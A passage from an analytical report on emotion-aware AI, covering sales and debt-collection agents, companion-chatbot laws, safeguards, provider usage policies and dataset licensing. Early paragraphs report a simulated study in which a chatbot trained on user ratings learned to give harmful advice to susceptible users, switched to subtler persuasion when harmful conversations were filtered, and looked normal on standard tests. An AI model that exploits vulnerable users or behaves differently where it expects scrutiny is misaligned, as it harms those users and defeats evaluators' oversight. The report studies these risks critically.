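Unlike the reply to a goodbye, this strategy depends on identifying susceptible users correctly. In the example, encouraging a susceptible user gains 0.6 of a thumbs-up on average, and encouraging an ordinary user by mistake loses 0.8. The strategy therefore improves ratings only when the model is at least 57% sure that a user is susceptible, by the same formula as for tailored political messages. Because ordinary users outnumber susceptible ones by 49 to 1, a model that catches 80% of the susceptible users can misjudge only about 1.2% of the others before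 it loses more ratings than it gains. If it misjudged 10% of them, it would lose about 78 ratings per 1,000 users and gain fewer than 10, and training would push it back towards sound advice. More accurate recognition could allow targeting to improve ratings where it currently does not.

Williams and colleagues gave their simulated users backgrounds that made the susceptible ones fairly easy to spot, for example by implying that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. The model also learned to target susceptible users from other cues, so the result did not rely on that particular description. But the study had no real users, and real people reveal such traits less clearly.

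The obvious remedies only partly worked. The researchers mixed in ordinary safety examples, which made up as much as three-quarters of the training data. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on some safety tests. They also used another model to remove harmful conversations before training. This stopped the lie about the ticket, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often showed little or no change, because a model that misbehaves with only 2% of users can behave normally in tests that resemble conversations with the rest.

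In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. This supports the idea that training on user approval can make a chatbot flatter its users, although it doesn't show that the model singled out vulnerable people.

### Sales agents

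Companies that sell goods can reward a model directly for purchases. In *Selling in the Wild*, Tannenbaum (2026) tested Javo, a sales agent trained on 4.6 million commercial conversations. Part of the training compared sellers' replies from similar points in different conversations and favoured those followed by progress towards a sale. From May to September 2026, Tannenbaum randomly assigned 14.8 million visitors on 100 websites to Javo, a general-purpose model with the same tools, or no agent. Some sites also had human sales staff.

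Javo raised revenue per visitor by 10% compared with no agent, with a plausible range of 5% to 15%. Among visitors who used the chat, it made 22% more sales than the general-purpose model. It did about as well as the human staff, at 1.8% of their cost per conversation. Javo's maker ran the trial and has an interest in the result, but the design is strong, and customers knew they were talking to an AI. In an experiment published in 2019, which Tannenbaum cites, telling people at the start of a sales call that they were talking to an AI cut purchases by almost 80%.

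Nobody tested whether Javo reads or uses customers' emotions. Its advantage may come from asking better questions or recommending more suitable sofas. Returns, complaints and unsupported product claims stayed within limits set in advance, so there is no sign that it sold mainly by misleading people. But these measures would miss some exploitation. Someone who buys an expensive mattress at 2 a.m. because they are miserable may keep it and never complain. Like the shop chatbot discussed earlier, an agent trained this way could learn to take advantage of such moods. A company could check for this by comparing how often distressed and calm customers later regret what they bought.

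### Debt collection

Debt collectors have more reason to care about emotions, because most of the people they contact are under strain. *EQ-Negotiator* (Liu, Long and Brintrup, 2025) cites an analysis of real collection calls from 2021, which found that borrowers repaid sooner when the collector evoked happiness or fear, and later when the collector provoked anger. An agent rewarded only for fast repayment could therefore learn to frighten people without making them angry.

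The earlier *EQ-Negotiator* system was meant to make an AI debt collector less passive. For instance, it could respond to persistent hostility with "measured anger". A later version with the same name, by Long, Liu and colleagues (2025), sorts each message from a debtor into one of seven classes: joy, sadness, anger, fear, surprise, disgust or neutral. It then uses a table of payoffs for both sides to choose which emotion the collector should express. If at least four of the debtor's last five messages were negative, it switches to a statistical model that also considers how the conversation has developed.

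The system serves the collector's interests by picking the emotion with the highest payoff for the collector. In the payoff table, if the debtor is angry, a sad reply is worth 2 points to the debtor and 1 to the collector, while a neutral reply is worth 1 to the debtor and 2 to the collector, so the system would not choose the sad reply. The researchers based the starting values on psychological theory and did not measure them on real debtors.

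With this method, a small Llama model reached an agreement in 70% of negotiations, up from 40%. Another small model, DeepSeek-7B, went from 50% to 75% when the debtor was sad, but stayed at 75% when the debtor was angry. GPT-4o-mini played the debtor each time. GPT-5 judged the conversations and found less manipulation with the method. For example, DeepSeek-7B's expressions of sympathy without a real concession fell from 1.6 to 1.2 per negotiation.

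An agent that adapts to emotion is not necessarily more manipulative, and a clumsy debt collector may bully people more than a perceptive one. But the paper largely treats debtors' emotions as tactics, such as "feigned distress". Its instructions for recognising emotion also favour classifying resistance and defensiveness as anger rather than fear or sadness. A frightened parent who writes "I can't pay, stop calling me" could be labelled "angry" and receive a firmer reply.

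Later systems learn their emotional strategy. *EmoDistill* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system, EmoDebt, that searches for the sequence of emotions that recovers debt most effectively. The EmoDistill system learns which of 28 emotions to express at each point, from 8,000 AI-to-AI negotiations in each of four areas, including debt. Part of its reward depends on the other side conceding more than EmoDistill does. Removing the explicit choice of emotion substantially reduced its overall results. It mainly learns how to display emotions, and a person on the other side might see through the display or hang up.

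*Everyone is unique* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 genuine collection conversations from a financial technology company to create 11,000 fictional debtors, with details such as their emotional resilience, financial knowledge and understanding of the law. The agent trained in the study, DebtGPT, earns rewards for recovering money and for treating the debtor with empathy, respect and transparency. The second reward is a safeguard if it is weighted heavily enough. Without it, an agent trained on these profiles could learn not to correct a debtor's mistaken fear of prison, because frightened people are more likely to pay.

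Language models also played these debtors, and they may be too compliant. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) compares simulated buyers with real purchase outcomes.

Real borrowers were harder to persuade. In *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied a Chinese online lender that used both AI and human callers to collect overdue loans. After about a month, AI callers had recovered 9 percentage points less of the overdue amount than human callers, and after a year the gap was still about 5 points. In a randomised experiment, borrowers were 21 percentage points less likely to promise an AI than a human that they would pay, and less likely to keep the promises they made to an AI.

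The study includes data from 2021, when voice systems were much worse, so today's agents might narrow the gap. Part of it may remain if people feel less obliged to keep a promise to a machine, which would fit the finding that guilt did not keep people talking to Jessie. This is less reassuring about long-term users of companion apps, who may come to feel that they owe the companion something.

### Relief from loneliness

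Companion apps also help people. Earlier work by De Freitas and others found that talking to an AI companion reduces loneliness, largely because people feel heard. One dataset from that work covers 314 people who talked to a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes a day over a week. Feeling heard requires the companion to respond to what someone feels, including what they only imply, so this benefit depends on the same emotion recognition that may make exploitation easier.

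A week is too short to show whether people become dependent on a companion or stop calling their friends. But the fixed sessions gave the chatbot little opportunity to prolong a conversation, so people could evidently benefit without being kept talking. In the goodbye experiments, enjoyment did not explain why people stayed longer. A company could probably drop the tactics it uses to prolong conversations and keep much of what makes its product worth having.

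When the companion app Replika removed its erotic role-play feature, some users reacted with something like grief. Their distress suggests that the relationship mattered to them and that the company had considerable power over them. A small percentage of companion users disclose a mental-health crisis, and research cited by De Freitas and colleagues found that chatbots often respond badly. Even if chatbots gave lonely adults lasting relief on average, that would not make up for a reply that pushes a user in crisis towards suicide.

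### Companion laws and lawsuits

California's SB 243, which the governor signed on 13 October 2025, was one of the first laws written for companion chatbots. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) explains that the law covers AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over multiple interactions. The law has applied since 1 January 2026. Operators must make clear that the companion is an AI, publish a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts and report annually to the state. Users can sue over violations.

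None of these duties stops a companion chatbot from begging an adult to stay. Jessie's users knew they were talking to a chatbot, and the manipulative replies still worked. The law also excludes bots used solely for customer service, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Companion Chatbots (SB 243) enters into force with grace period*. It therefore probably doesn't cover a shop's sales bot, and a debt collector's bot hardly fits the definition of a companion.

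California went further for children in September 2026. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that the governor signed a set of bills on the 10th that include limits on chatbot sessions. The bills also penalise technology companies for harm to children, according to Education Week's *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media* (2026). A session limit reduces what a chatbot can gain by manipulating users into staying when they try to leave, and nobody has to decide which replies are manipulative. It does not protect adults or stop a companion chatbot from using a child's loneliness to sell something in the first five minutes.

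New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to detect and respond to signs of suicidal thoughts. Operators must also remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person.

In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services that would prohibit emotional manipulation. The rules would also require providers to assess users' emotions and dependence, and to intervene in cases of extreme emotion or addiction. To comply, a provider would need the same kind of emotion recognition that an exploitative app could use, and a record of which users are most attached. The requirement could protect people in danger, but only if the provider keeps that record away from the staff and software responsible for increasing engagement.

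In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta and OpenAI, to explain how they make money from users' engagement with companion chatbots and how they test the chatbots for harm to children. The orders were part of a study and did not accuse any company of breaking the law.

On 14 October 2026, eight US states, including Arizona and West Virginia, filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI. In *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) write that many of the claims resemble those that Meta settled in August over teenagers' use of social media, and describe five new complaints by private plaintiffs. Families have also sued after suicides. The parents of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died in 2025, sued OpenAI that year, and Law360's *OpenAI Hit With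 Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* reports a similar suit by a Canadian mother over her daughter's death.

The lawsuits over suicides concern what a chatbot said to someone in danger, not whether it inferred emotions accurately. A chatbot can fail a suicidal user because it misses the signs, or because it recognises them and keeps agreeing with the user. Better recognition would help only in the first case. Because plaintiffs can demand internal documents, court proceedings may also reveal what an outside audit cannot, such as whether a company wrote a harmful instruction, rewarded the behaviour in training, or saw it in test results and released the product anyway.

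## Safeguards in deployed systems

Safeguards in a deployed system are meant to prevent harm, while lawsuits usually begin after someone has been hurt. But the operator (the employer, campaign or app company that runs the system) controls most of these safeguards, so they prevent careless misuse better than deliberate misuse.

### Consent and a mode without sensing

Opt-in sensing stays off until a person agrees to it, and it suits companion apps best. A user could let an app look for signs of a crisis without letting it use the same reading to time a subscription offer. The app would have to ask about each use separately, because a single "I agree" would cover both. EU rules on political advertising already require separate consent of this kind.

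Consent protects workers least, since people like the call-centre staff with the webcams must sign or lose their jobs. Even when employees are free to refuse, managers should not be able to see who opted in, because if 48 of 50 do, a manager may wonder what the other two are hiding. A user's consent also does not cover the other people in a conversation, such as a partner whose chat with the user is analysed by an app.

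A mode with no sensing gives the same service to people who refuse emotion recognition. This is simple with a camera or a wristband, because the user can cover the lens or take off the band. It is harder with text, because a chatbot has to read a message to answer it, and its model may represent the emotion internally in the process, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. For a chatbot, "no sensing" can realistically mean only that the company does not record emotions or use them to choose replies and offers, which users cannot check from the conversation.

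### Disclosure and Article 50(3)

People who know that a system uses emotion recognition can change what they show or trust the system less. Disclosure may explain why the chatbot with hidden access to heart-rate and pupil data lost most of its persuasive advantage halfway through the experiment. Disclosing only that a chatbot is an AI is less effective, and it did not protect Jessie's users.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(3) of the AI Act has required organisations that use emotion recognition systems to inform the people exposed to them. Ropes & Gray's *You talkin' to me?* notes that the EU's postponement of most high-risk rules to December 2027 left this duty largely untouched. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the duty covers both live analysis and later analysis of recordings, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide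 turnover. The Commission approved its more detailed *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* on 20 July 2026, but they were to apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages.

The notice does not have to give the system's purpose. A debt collector could announce emotion recognition at the start of a call without saying whether it uses the results to calm people or to find those who will give in to pressure. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* says that organisations can often combine the notice with the information they owe people under data-protection law. A combined notice is more useful because the GDPR requires organisations to explain why they process the data.

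Article 50(3) also covers only biometric data, so an app must tell users if it infers loneliness from their voice, but not if it infers it from their typed messages. Article 50(1) separately requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI, unless this is obvious, but not to disclose that they infer feelings. For typed messages, people in the EU therefore depend on the GDPR's general transparency rules, which the Hungarian authority enforced against Budapest Bank.

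### Group results, purpose and storage

A minimum group size protects individuals only if one person's emotion score makes little difference to the average. On a scale from 0 to 1, one person can move the average of five people by up to 0.2, but the average of 500 people by only 0.002. Adding random noise of about 0.02 to each average an employer publishes would hide any individual in the group of 500 and leave a useful result. In the group of five, it would hide very little, and enough noise to protect people would obscure the average.

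A manager who can repeat a query can also average out the noise. Averaging 100 answers, each with fresh noise, reduces the noise from 0.02 to 0.002. The employer should therefore calculate each figure once and publish only that result.

Reporting emotion scores only for groups mainly addresses misuse in employee monitoring. It does less to limit political messaging, because a campaign that knows a district is frightened can send everyone there the same message, and it doesn't suit companion apps, which have to respond to one user at a time. Employers can also punish whole groups, for example by closing the department with the highest resentment score, even if nobody saw an individual score.

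Purpose limits forbid operators from reusing emotion data for something else, and storage limits require them to delete it after a set time. Deletion alone does not prevent reuse. Budapest Bank, for example, kept its results only briefly but still reused them to rate its call staff.

Deleting emotion scores early can also hurt the people it is meant to protect. An employee who misses a promotion in June cannot challenge a score that the employer deleted in April. A better rule would be for employers to delete unused scores quickly, but show employees any score that influenced a decision and keep it until the time for an appeal has passed.

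### Correcting a reading

Inoshita proposes that operators tell people which emotion a system attributed to them and how confident it was, and let them correct or reject the result. To support this, Inoshita compares emotion recognition to a scale marked in grams, which may work perfectly and still be unable to show a difference of half a gram. Similarly, a system may measure differences between large groups well but be unable to determine what one ambiguous message meant.

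Inoshita accepts that people can also be wrong about their own feelings, but still gives them authority because they know the context best and take responsibility for how they interpret it. Where a message is barely ambiguous, Inoshita allows the system's reading limited authority.

A right to correct an emotion reading could make people reveal more about themselves. The sender of the weekend message might have to mention a daughter's birthday to rebut the label "resentful", much as the healthcare aide's colleague felt forced to disclose her pregnancy. A right to reject the label without giving a reason would avoid this.

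Letting users reject an emotion label does little to protect them when the label is correct. A lonely user of a companion app needs the company not to exploit their loneliness, and disputing the label doesn't help with that. Operators also should not always simply accept a denial. If a caller to a crisis line says "I'm fine", the service could drop the label and still gently ask again.

### Human review

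In human review, a person checks a system's output before anyone acts on it. In the earlier example of 1,000 employees, the detector flagged 40 people who were distressed and 95 who were not. Suppose a reviewer who knows the staff well dismisses 60% of the false flags and mistakenly dismisses 10% of the correct ones. That leaves 36 correct flags and 38 false ones, which raises the share of correct flags from 30% to 49%.

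Human review is a real improvement, but the reviewer needs information that the detector doesn't have. A reviewer who sees only the message and the score may simply accept the software's result. Review also reduces privacy, because someone has now looked into the feelings of 135 employees.

Human review does not protect against deliberate misuse, because the reviewer may be the manager who wants to know which employees are resentful. People also cannot check every reply from a chatbot with millions of users, although they can check a sample.

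### Abstention

A system can also abstain, giving no reading when its confidence is low. *Selective, Risk-Controlled Emotion Forecasting in Conversation*, from November 2026, applies this to predicting whether a speaker's emotion is about to change from when they last spoke. The system reports a prediction only if its confidence is above a threshold.

To set the threshold, the researchers run the system on conversations that already have emotion labels. For each conversation, they calculate the share of reported predictions that are wrong. If the system reports nothing, they count the share as zero. Raising the threshold can occasionally make this share worse, by removing a correct prediction, so they use the worst value at that threshold or any higher one. They then choose the lowest threshold that satisfies this condition:

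*n* / (*n* + 1) × *R* + 1 / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

Here *n* is the number of conversations, *R* is the average of their worst values and *α* is the target. With 99 conversations and a target of 10%, *R* can be at most 9.1%.

The guarantee is that the expected share of wrong predictions in a new conversation will be no higher than the target. It holds only if new conversations resemble those used to set the threshold, so a system calibrated on customer calls would need to be recalibrated for staff chat. Errors are measured against annotators' labels, not against what people felt.

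Most importantly, the guarantee does not limit the error rate among the predictions the system reports. Suppose it reports nothing in 86 of 100 conversations, and half its predictions are wrong in each of the other 14. The average error rate across all 100 conversations is 7%, which meets a 10% target.

Something similar happened in the tests. On one set of dialogues, a model with a 10% target averaged 7.7% overall, but 57% in the conversations where it reported anything. It made only about 2% of the predictions it could have made. These figures are rough because the test had just 68 usable conversations. On a larger set of everyday dialogues, the two averages were closer, at 8.6% and 15.4%.

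Abstention also makes a system miss most of what it is looking for. When the researchers set the threshold for alarms about a coming change, again with a 10% target, the share of real changes that the model caught fell from 66% to 6% on the everyday dialogues. A crisis line could not accept missing so many changes, but an employer that must not accuse anyone wrongly might.

The effect of abstaining also depends on the confidence measure. Abstaining when a language model's stated confidence was low improved the results in all six comparisons for one model and worsened them in all six for another, so an operator has to test this measure on each model.

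Abstention, in which a system gives no reading when its confidence is low, spares some people from being misread. It also helps those who misuse the system, such as a political campaign that tailors messages only for voters whose emotions its software classifies with high confidence.

### Detectors of manipulative dialogue

Software could also monitor conversations for manipulation. *SELF-PERCEPT* (Khanna, Seth and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 220 conversations from transcripts of the reality show *Survivor*, half of them manipulative. The model first lists what each person says and does, noting mismatches such as a sigh that accompanies agreement. It then infers people's attitudes from that list and decides whether anyone is using one of 11 manipulation techniques.

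With GPT-4o, the method reached 42% accuracy, compared with 39% for the next best prompt, a difference of about seven conversations. It found only a fifth of the techniques present (recall 0.20, compared with 0.32 for ordinary step-by-step prompting). The paper also reports an F1 score of 0.37, higher than both the precision (0.31) and the recall. That is impossible if all three are averaged in the same way, so the exact scores deserve little weight.

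The five student annotators also found the task difficult, and their agreement was only moderate, at 0.43. They found shaming fairly easy to recognise but had trouble with feigned innocence.

The study tested conversations between people competing for a prize, and newer models may do better. A chatbot's most effective tactics may also look harmless. For example, someone who had really forgotten to mention something could also hint at "one more thing".

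If a company uses a detector in training, the model may learn manipulation that the detector misses, as happened when Williams and colleagues filtered out harmful conversations. Detectors may be more useful to outside auditors, who can use them to find suspicious replies for people to read.

### What model providers forbid

Many operators build on another company's language model and must follow that company's rules. The table compares OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026; in force since 20 November), Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (in force since 12 November) and Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024).

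| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion inference at work | Banned unless necessary for medical or safety reasons | Banned in any setting except for medical or safety reasons; people can agree to analysis | No specific rule; bans monitoring people without consent |
| Political persuasion | Bans mass or personalised campaign messages and public campaign chatbots | Bans deception, fake accounts and voter suppression | Bans misleading claims about democratic processes that are meant to deceive |
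| Manipulation | Bans manipulating people or exploiting their vulnerabilities | Bans manipulative techniques that impair decision-making | Bans fraud and deception; no specific rule on manipulation |
| Decisions about workers | Human review of high-stakes actions | Review by a qualified person; the worker must know AI was involved | Human supervision of harmful automated decisions |

OpenAI's workplace rule has the same exceptions as the ban in the EU AI Act but is not limited to biometric data. An employer in France that asked ChatGPT which staff messages sounded resentful would therefore break OpenAI's rule but not the Act's ban.

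Anthropic's rule also applies outside workplaces, but it makes more allowance for consent. The webcam call centre could point to its signed consent forms, and the rule doesn't specify whether consent counts if someone would lose their job for refusing. The rule also allows aggregated analysis for any purpose the policy doesn't forbid.

Anthropic's policy wording on manipulation resembles Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act but does not require significant harm. It could therefore cover a shop chatbot that costs each distressed customer an unnecessary £40. The policy also names predatory lending and abusive debt collection.

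The companies differ most on politics. OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* prohibits using its models to produce personalised campaign messages, even if a person reviews each one, or to decide which voter should receive which message. OpenAI says these limits give the public and governments more time to adapt to AI. Campaigns may still use its models for internal research and for speeches that a person will deliver.

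Anthropic has loosened its rules on political content. It used to ban all campaign and lobbying content, but according to its *Usage policy update*, this also blocked policy research and civic education. The *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) puts the rules on deceptive campaigns, political or commercial, in one section. The new policy also drops the blanket ban on personalised vote targeting, according to *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026). A campaign may now be able to use Claude to write accurate messages for different groups of voters, but the rule on emotion recognition would still prohibit using Claude to work out which voters are afraid without their consent.

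Providers can warn or suspend customers who break the rules. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) describes an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week, in which about 0.002%, or about five conversations, contained requests that broke the company's election rules. But the number of conversations is a poor measure of harm, because a single conversation could produce a program that sends a million messages.

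*ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?* (Hussain, 2026) reports that ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of 55 plain requests for surveillance assistance. Written rules alone therefore do not reliably prevent such help.

### Withdrawals and a voluntary standard

A company can also stop selling emotion recognition. In June 2022, Microsoft announced that it would retire the feature of its Azure Face service that inferred emotions from facial images. New customers lost access at once, and existing customers had a year to stop using it. Microsoft cited the lack of scientific agreement on what emotions are, the difficulty of generalising across regions and groups of people, and privacy concerns.

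A withdrawal like this works even against customers who intend misuse, and it most affects those that cannot build their own system. It does not affect rival products, and customers that analysed faces could switch to analysing text, which general-purpose models can now do. A company's exit can also make its technology more widely available, as when Kintsugi closed and made its voice-screening work open source.

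IEEE 7014, a standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2024, sets out ethical practices for designing and using systems with "emulated empathy", meaning those that identify, measure, respond to or simulate emotions. It is relevant to companion apps because it covers how a system responds as well as what it infers. The standard is voluntary unless a law refers to it or a customer writes it into a contract, and a company that profits from users' loneliness has little reason to adopt it.

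### When the operator is the misuser

Someone other than the employer has to control the safeguards on emotion recognition at work. Otherwise, an employer that wants to know which employees will complain about weekend work can write a vague notice, lower the confidence threshold, appoint a friendly reviewer and keep a private copy of the scores.

The most dependable protection is for the employer never to have the data. Workers who discuss a grievance in an encrypted group on their own phones leave nothing in the company's archive to analyse. This does not protect the messages they must send to do their jobs.

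A model provider can cut off an employer it catches misusing its model, but the employer can then switch to an open model on its own computers. Legal duties still apply, and a regulator can demand records and impose fines whichever model the employer uses, but only if somebody reports the employer or an inspector checks.

Outsiders can test chatbots without the company's cooperation, as De Freitas and colleagues did with companion apps. Auditors could send a shop's chatbot 200 calm enquiries about a broken washing machine and 200 that differ only in sounding distressed. If it offered expensive credit in 20% of the calm conversations and 30% of the distressed ones, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in 50. The auditors could detect this difference without knowing whether anyone intended it or whether the system labelled emotions.

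Such tests can also show how a public campaign chatbot responds to frightened voters. They are much less useful inside a workplace, where outsiders cannot send test messages or see what reaches a manager's dashboard. An inspector or employee representatives would instead need access to the system's settings and to a log that managers cannot edit, showing who looked up whose scores.

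## Releasing datasets and models, and what open licences can prevent

Many of the tools that an employer, a campaign or an app company could misuse began as research. Before anyone deploys them, the researchers behind the datasets and models decide who may have copies and on what terms. Those terms can prevent misuse only if they cover it and someone can enforce them.

### Release choices, from most to least open

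GoEmotions, which Google researchers published in 2020, contains about 58,000 Reddit comments, each labelled with one or more of 27 emotions or as neutral. Google's repository offers its datasets under CC BY 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that requires little more than credit. The dataset's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, instead lists Apache 2.0, a software licence. Either licence allows a company to use the labels to build a scanner for staff messages. A popular classifier trained on them, roberta-base-go_emotions, has the equally permissive MIT licence. The Reddit users who wrote the comments had no say in how they were labelled, licensed or used.

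Researchers can advise against certain uses of a dataset or model and still release it under a licence that permits them. *Sympatheia* (Dindar, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a voice assistant that adapts its replies to the user's emotion. Its documentation puts covert emotion sensing, surveillance, manipulation, impersonation, diagnosis and high-stakes decisions out of scope. But the dataset is under CC BY 4.0, the code and added model weights are under Apache 2.0, and neither licence contains this list. A company could therefore use the assistant for covert sensing in a companion app without breaking either licence. The added weights work only with GLM-4-Voice, another developer's model, so any limits in that model's licence would still apply.

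The software cannot enforce the list either. It accepts the user's estimated emotion as two numbers between −1 and 1, one for valence and one for arousal, and these don't show whether the user agreed to be on camera. If camera software is 60% sure of sadness and 40% sure of a neutral mood, the system multiplies the coordinates for sadness (−0.75 and −0.65) by 0.6 to get −0.45 and −0.39. In a test, ten volunteers acted out emotions on camera while asking neutral questions. Using the two numbers raised the average empathy score of the replies, as judged by another AI model, from 1.98 to 3.39 out of 5.

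Researchers can also release labels without the text. In *EmoStance*, Jin, Ge and Tian (2026) had four language models each choose an emoji for 99,556 messages from EmpatheticDialogues, an existing collection of conversations about emotional situations. They share the emoji and confidence scores for non-commercial research only, and users must get the conversations from the original source under its terms. This respects the source's licence and avoids spreading personal stories further, but the source is freely available, so getting the text takes only one more download. The approach protects people better when the source can still change. For instance, if a dataset lists only the ID numbers of social media posts, new users cannot retrieve a post that its writer has deleted.

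Sun and colleagues chose the CC BY-NC-ND 4.0 licence for the CAREBench dataset to reduce misuse, such as inferring people's emotions without consent or manipulating them. The licence allows sharing with credit but bars commercial use (NC) and the sharing of modified versions (ND). The code is under the MIT licence, which has neither restriction.

Gated access is stricter, because people must identify themselves and accept conditions before they get the data. How well this works depends on who reviews the requests. Hugging Face lets authors review each request themselves or have the site approve them all automatically, in which case anyone who accepts the conditions gets the data. A secure enclave gives more control, because researchers run their programs where the data is stored and leave without a copy. Mohammad points to a 2021 research competition on language and clinical psychology that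 kept its data in one.

The last option is to withhold material. Dindar and colleagues published their synthetic dialogues but not the recordings of the ten volunteers. This seems right, since no licence term can stop someone from recognising a face.

### What the Ethics Sheet asks of authors

Mohammad's ethics sheet lists 50 considerations for emotion recognition: ten on the design of the task, 13 on data, eight on methods, ten on impact and evaluation, and nine on privacy and social groups. Anyone working in the field should think them through well before building anything, while they can still choose a different task.

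One consideration is who benefits from the work and whether it shifts power away from people who already have a lot of it. A tool that helps managers detect resentment among employees does badly on this criterion, however accurate it is. Mohammad's sheet also lists inappropriate uses, including persecuting dissidents, raising insurance premiums based on someone's social media posts, and targeting advertising at people when they are emotionally vulnerable. It treats predictions about individuals as riskier than trends in large groups, partly because a system often has little information about any one person and relies on what is typical.

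Mohammad asks authors who release data to respect the terms of the platform it came from, anonymise private material, describe the annotators and let people remove their own information. Letting people remove their information conflicts with an open release, because Creative Commons licences are irrevocable and authors cannot delete a record from copies that others have already downloaded. Researchers who want to honour removal requests need gated access, or at least a list of everyone who has the data.

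The sheet leaves open whether anyone should build these systems, and authors can answer all of its questions honestly and still publish. Mohammad presents it as one perspective, invites others to write competing sheets, and warns about "ethics washing", or using talk of ethics as a cover.

The checklists that conferences require have the same weakness. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (Radwan, 2026) presents a way to extract a sentiment score from existing models, and acknowledges that the method makes it cheaper to build such tools and to steer some models' output. Radwan answered "N/A" to the checklist's question about safeguards, on the grounds that the work released no new models or datasets. Elsewhere on the form, Radwan lists 450 short texts as a new asset and plans to release the code under the MIT licence. The form did not require Radwan to address the risk that the paper acknowledges.

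### Use restrictions and open source

Authors who want more than a warning can forbid specific uses in the licence, but this conflicts with the Open Source Definition, which the Open Source Initiative has maintained since 1998 and most of the software industry treats as the standard. Its sixth criterion prohibits licences from preventing anyone from using a program in a particular field of endeavour, and gives business and genetic research as examples. Workplace surveillance is also a field of endeavour, so a licence that bans it is not open source by that definition, and neither is one that bans commercial use.

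The rule that open source licences cannot forbid particular uses exists for practical reasons. A program may combine hundreds of components, and if each had its own list of forbidden uses, nobody could use the program without checking every list. Authors also disagree about what is harmful. One might ban military use and another abortion clinics, and a hospital that treats soldiers could breach both licences. The argument against the rule is that it was written for software in general, while an emotion classifier has a much narrower set of uses, some of them plainly bad. Authors can still restrict those uses, but they should not call the result open source.

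Responsible AI licences, or RAILs, let people use, change and share a model, but they forbid a list of uses and oblige anyone who passes on the model or a modified version to pass on the list too. The idea dates from 2018. The developers of the language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion adopted RAILs in 2022, and McDuff and colleagues (2024) counted roughly 40,000 repositories with them by the end of 2023. That figure overstates how many developers chose a RAIL, because anyone who publishes a modified version of Stable Diffusion has to keep its restrictions.

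Critics object first that the forbidden uses are vague. A ban on "surveillance" might cover a burnout detector for GitHub that shows the score only to the contributor, or an auditor who collects a company's chatbot replies. Such a vague restriction would mainly deter people who were unlikely to do harm, because a careful hospital lawyer would probably advise against using the model, while a careless employer would never read the licence.

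Better drafting could partly fix the vagueness of licence restrictions. A clause might forbid using the model "to infer the emotional state of an identifiable worker for that worker's employer". This would still allow private writing assistants and most research, and a company's legal department could apply it without much guesswork. It would not cover political campaigns or companion apps, though, and each extra clause would bring back some of the vagueness.

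The second objection is that even well-drafted clauses are weakly enforced. Supporters can fairly reply that many companies follow licences without being sued, because their lawyers check a product's components before release. A clause also gives a hosting site a clear reason to remove a product that breaks it. Both replies apply better to a product on public sale than to a script that an analyst runs on exported staff messages.

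### Whether the terms reach the three misusers

The table shows how common licence terms apply to an employer that scores staff chat for resentment, a political party that looks for frightened voters, and a companion app that exploits loneliness. OpenRAIL-M is the type of responsible AI licence that grew out of the BLOOM project.

| Terms | Private employer | Public employer | Party campaign | Companion app |
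|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT, Apache 2.0 or CC BY | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| List of out-of-scope uses in the documentation | Advice only | Advice only | Advice only | Advice only |
| Non-commercial | Probably barred | Arguably allowed | Arguably allowed | Barred |
| OpenRAIL-M | Barred if illegal, discriminatory or a fully automated decision that affects legal rights | Same | Barred if it exploits a vulnerable group harmfully or spreads harmful falsehoods | Barred if it exploits a vulnerable group harmfully |

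Creative Commons defines non-commercial use as use that is not primarily intended for, or directed towards, commercial advantage or payment. The definition concerns the use, not the type of user. A city council that predicts which of its social workers will resign earns nothing from the prediction. It saves recruitment costs, but so does almost anything an employer does well, so a court might not treat the saving as commercial advantage. A political party that uses the tool to win votes is not seeking commercial advantage either, though its argument would be weaker if it used the tool to raise money. But councils and parties often buy software from vendors, whose use is clearly commercial. The non-commercial term therefore mainly restricts public bodies and parties that lack the staff to build their own tools.

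Sun and colleagues describe their licence as prohibiting derivative works, but version 4.0 lets people adapt the material for non-commercial purposes as long as they do not share the result. The ban on derivatives would therefore not stop a council from adapting CAREBench for non-commercial internal use.

OpenRAIL-M's clause on vulnerability protects only groups defined by age or by social, physical or mental characteristics. Like Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act, it may not cover someone who is temporarily distressed. The licence's clause on automated decisions does not apply when a manager reads the model's scores and then makes the decision.

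### Whether a dataset's licence binds a model trained on it

A copyright licence permits acts that the law would otherwise forbid, such as copying. Where the law already allows an act, nobody needs the licence and its conditions do not apply, as Creative Commons licences state. EU law lets anyone with lawful access copy works for text and data mining unless the owner has reserved that right, and lawyers disagree about whether a non-commercial licence counts as a reservation. In the United States, the question is whether training is fair use, and courts have decided it differently in different cases.

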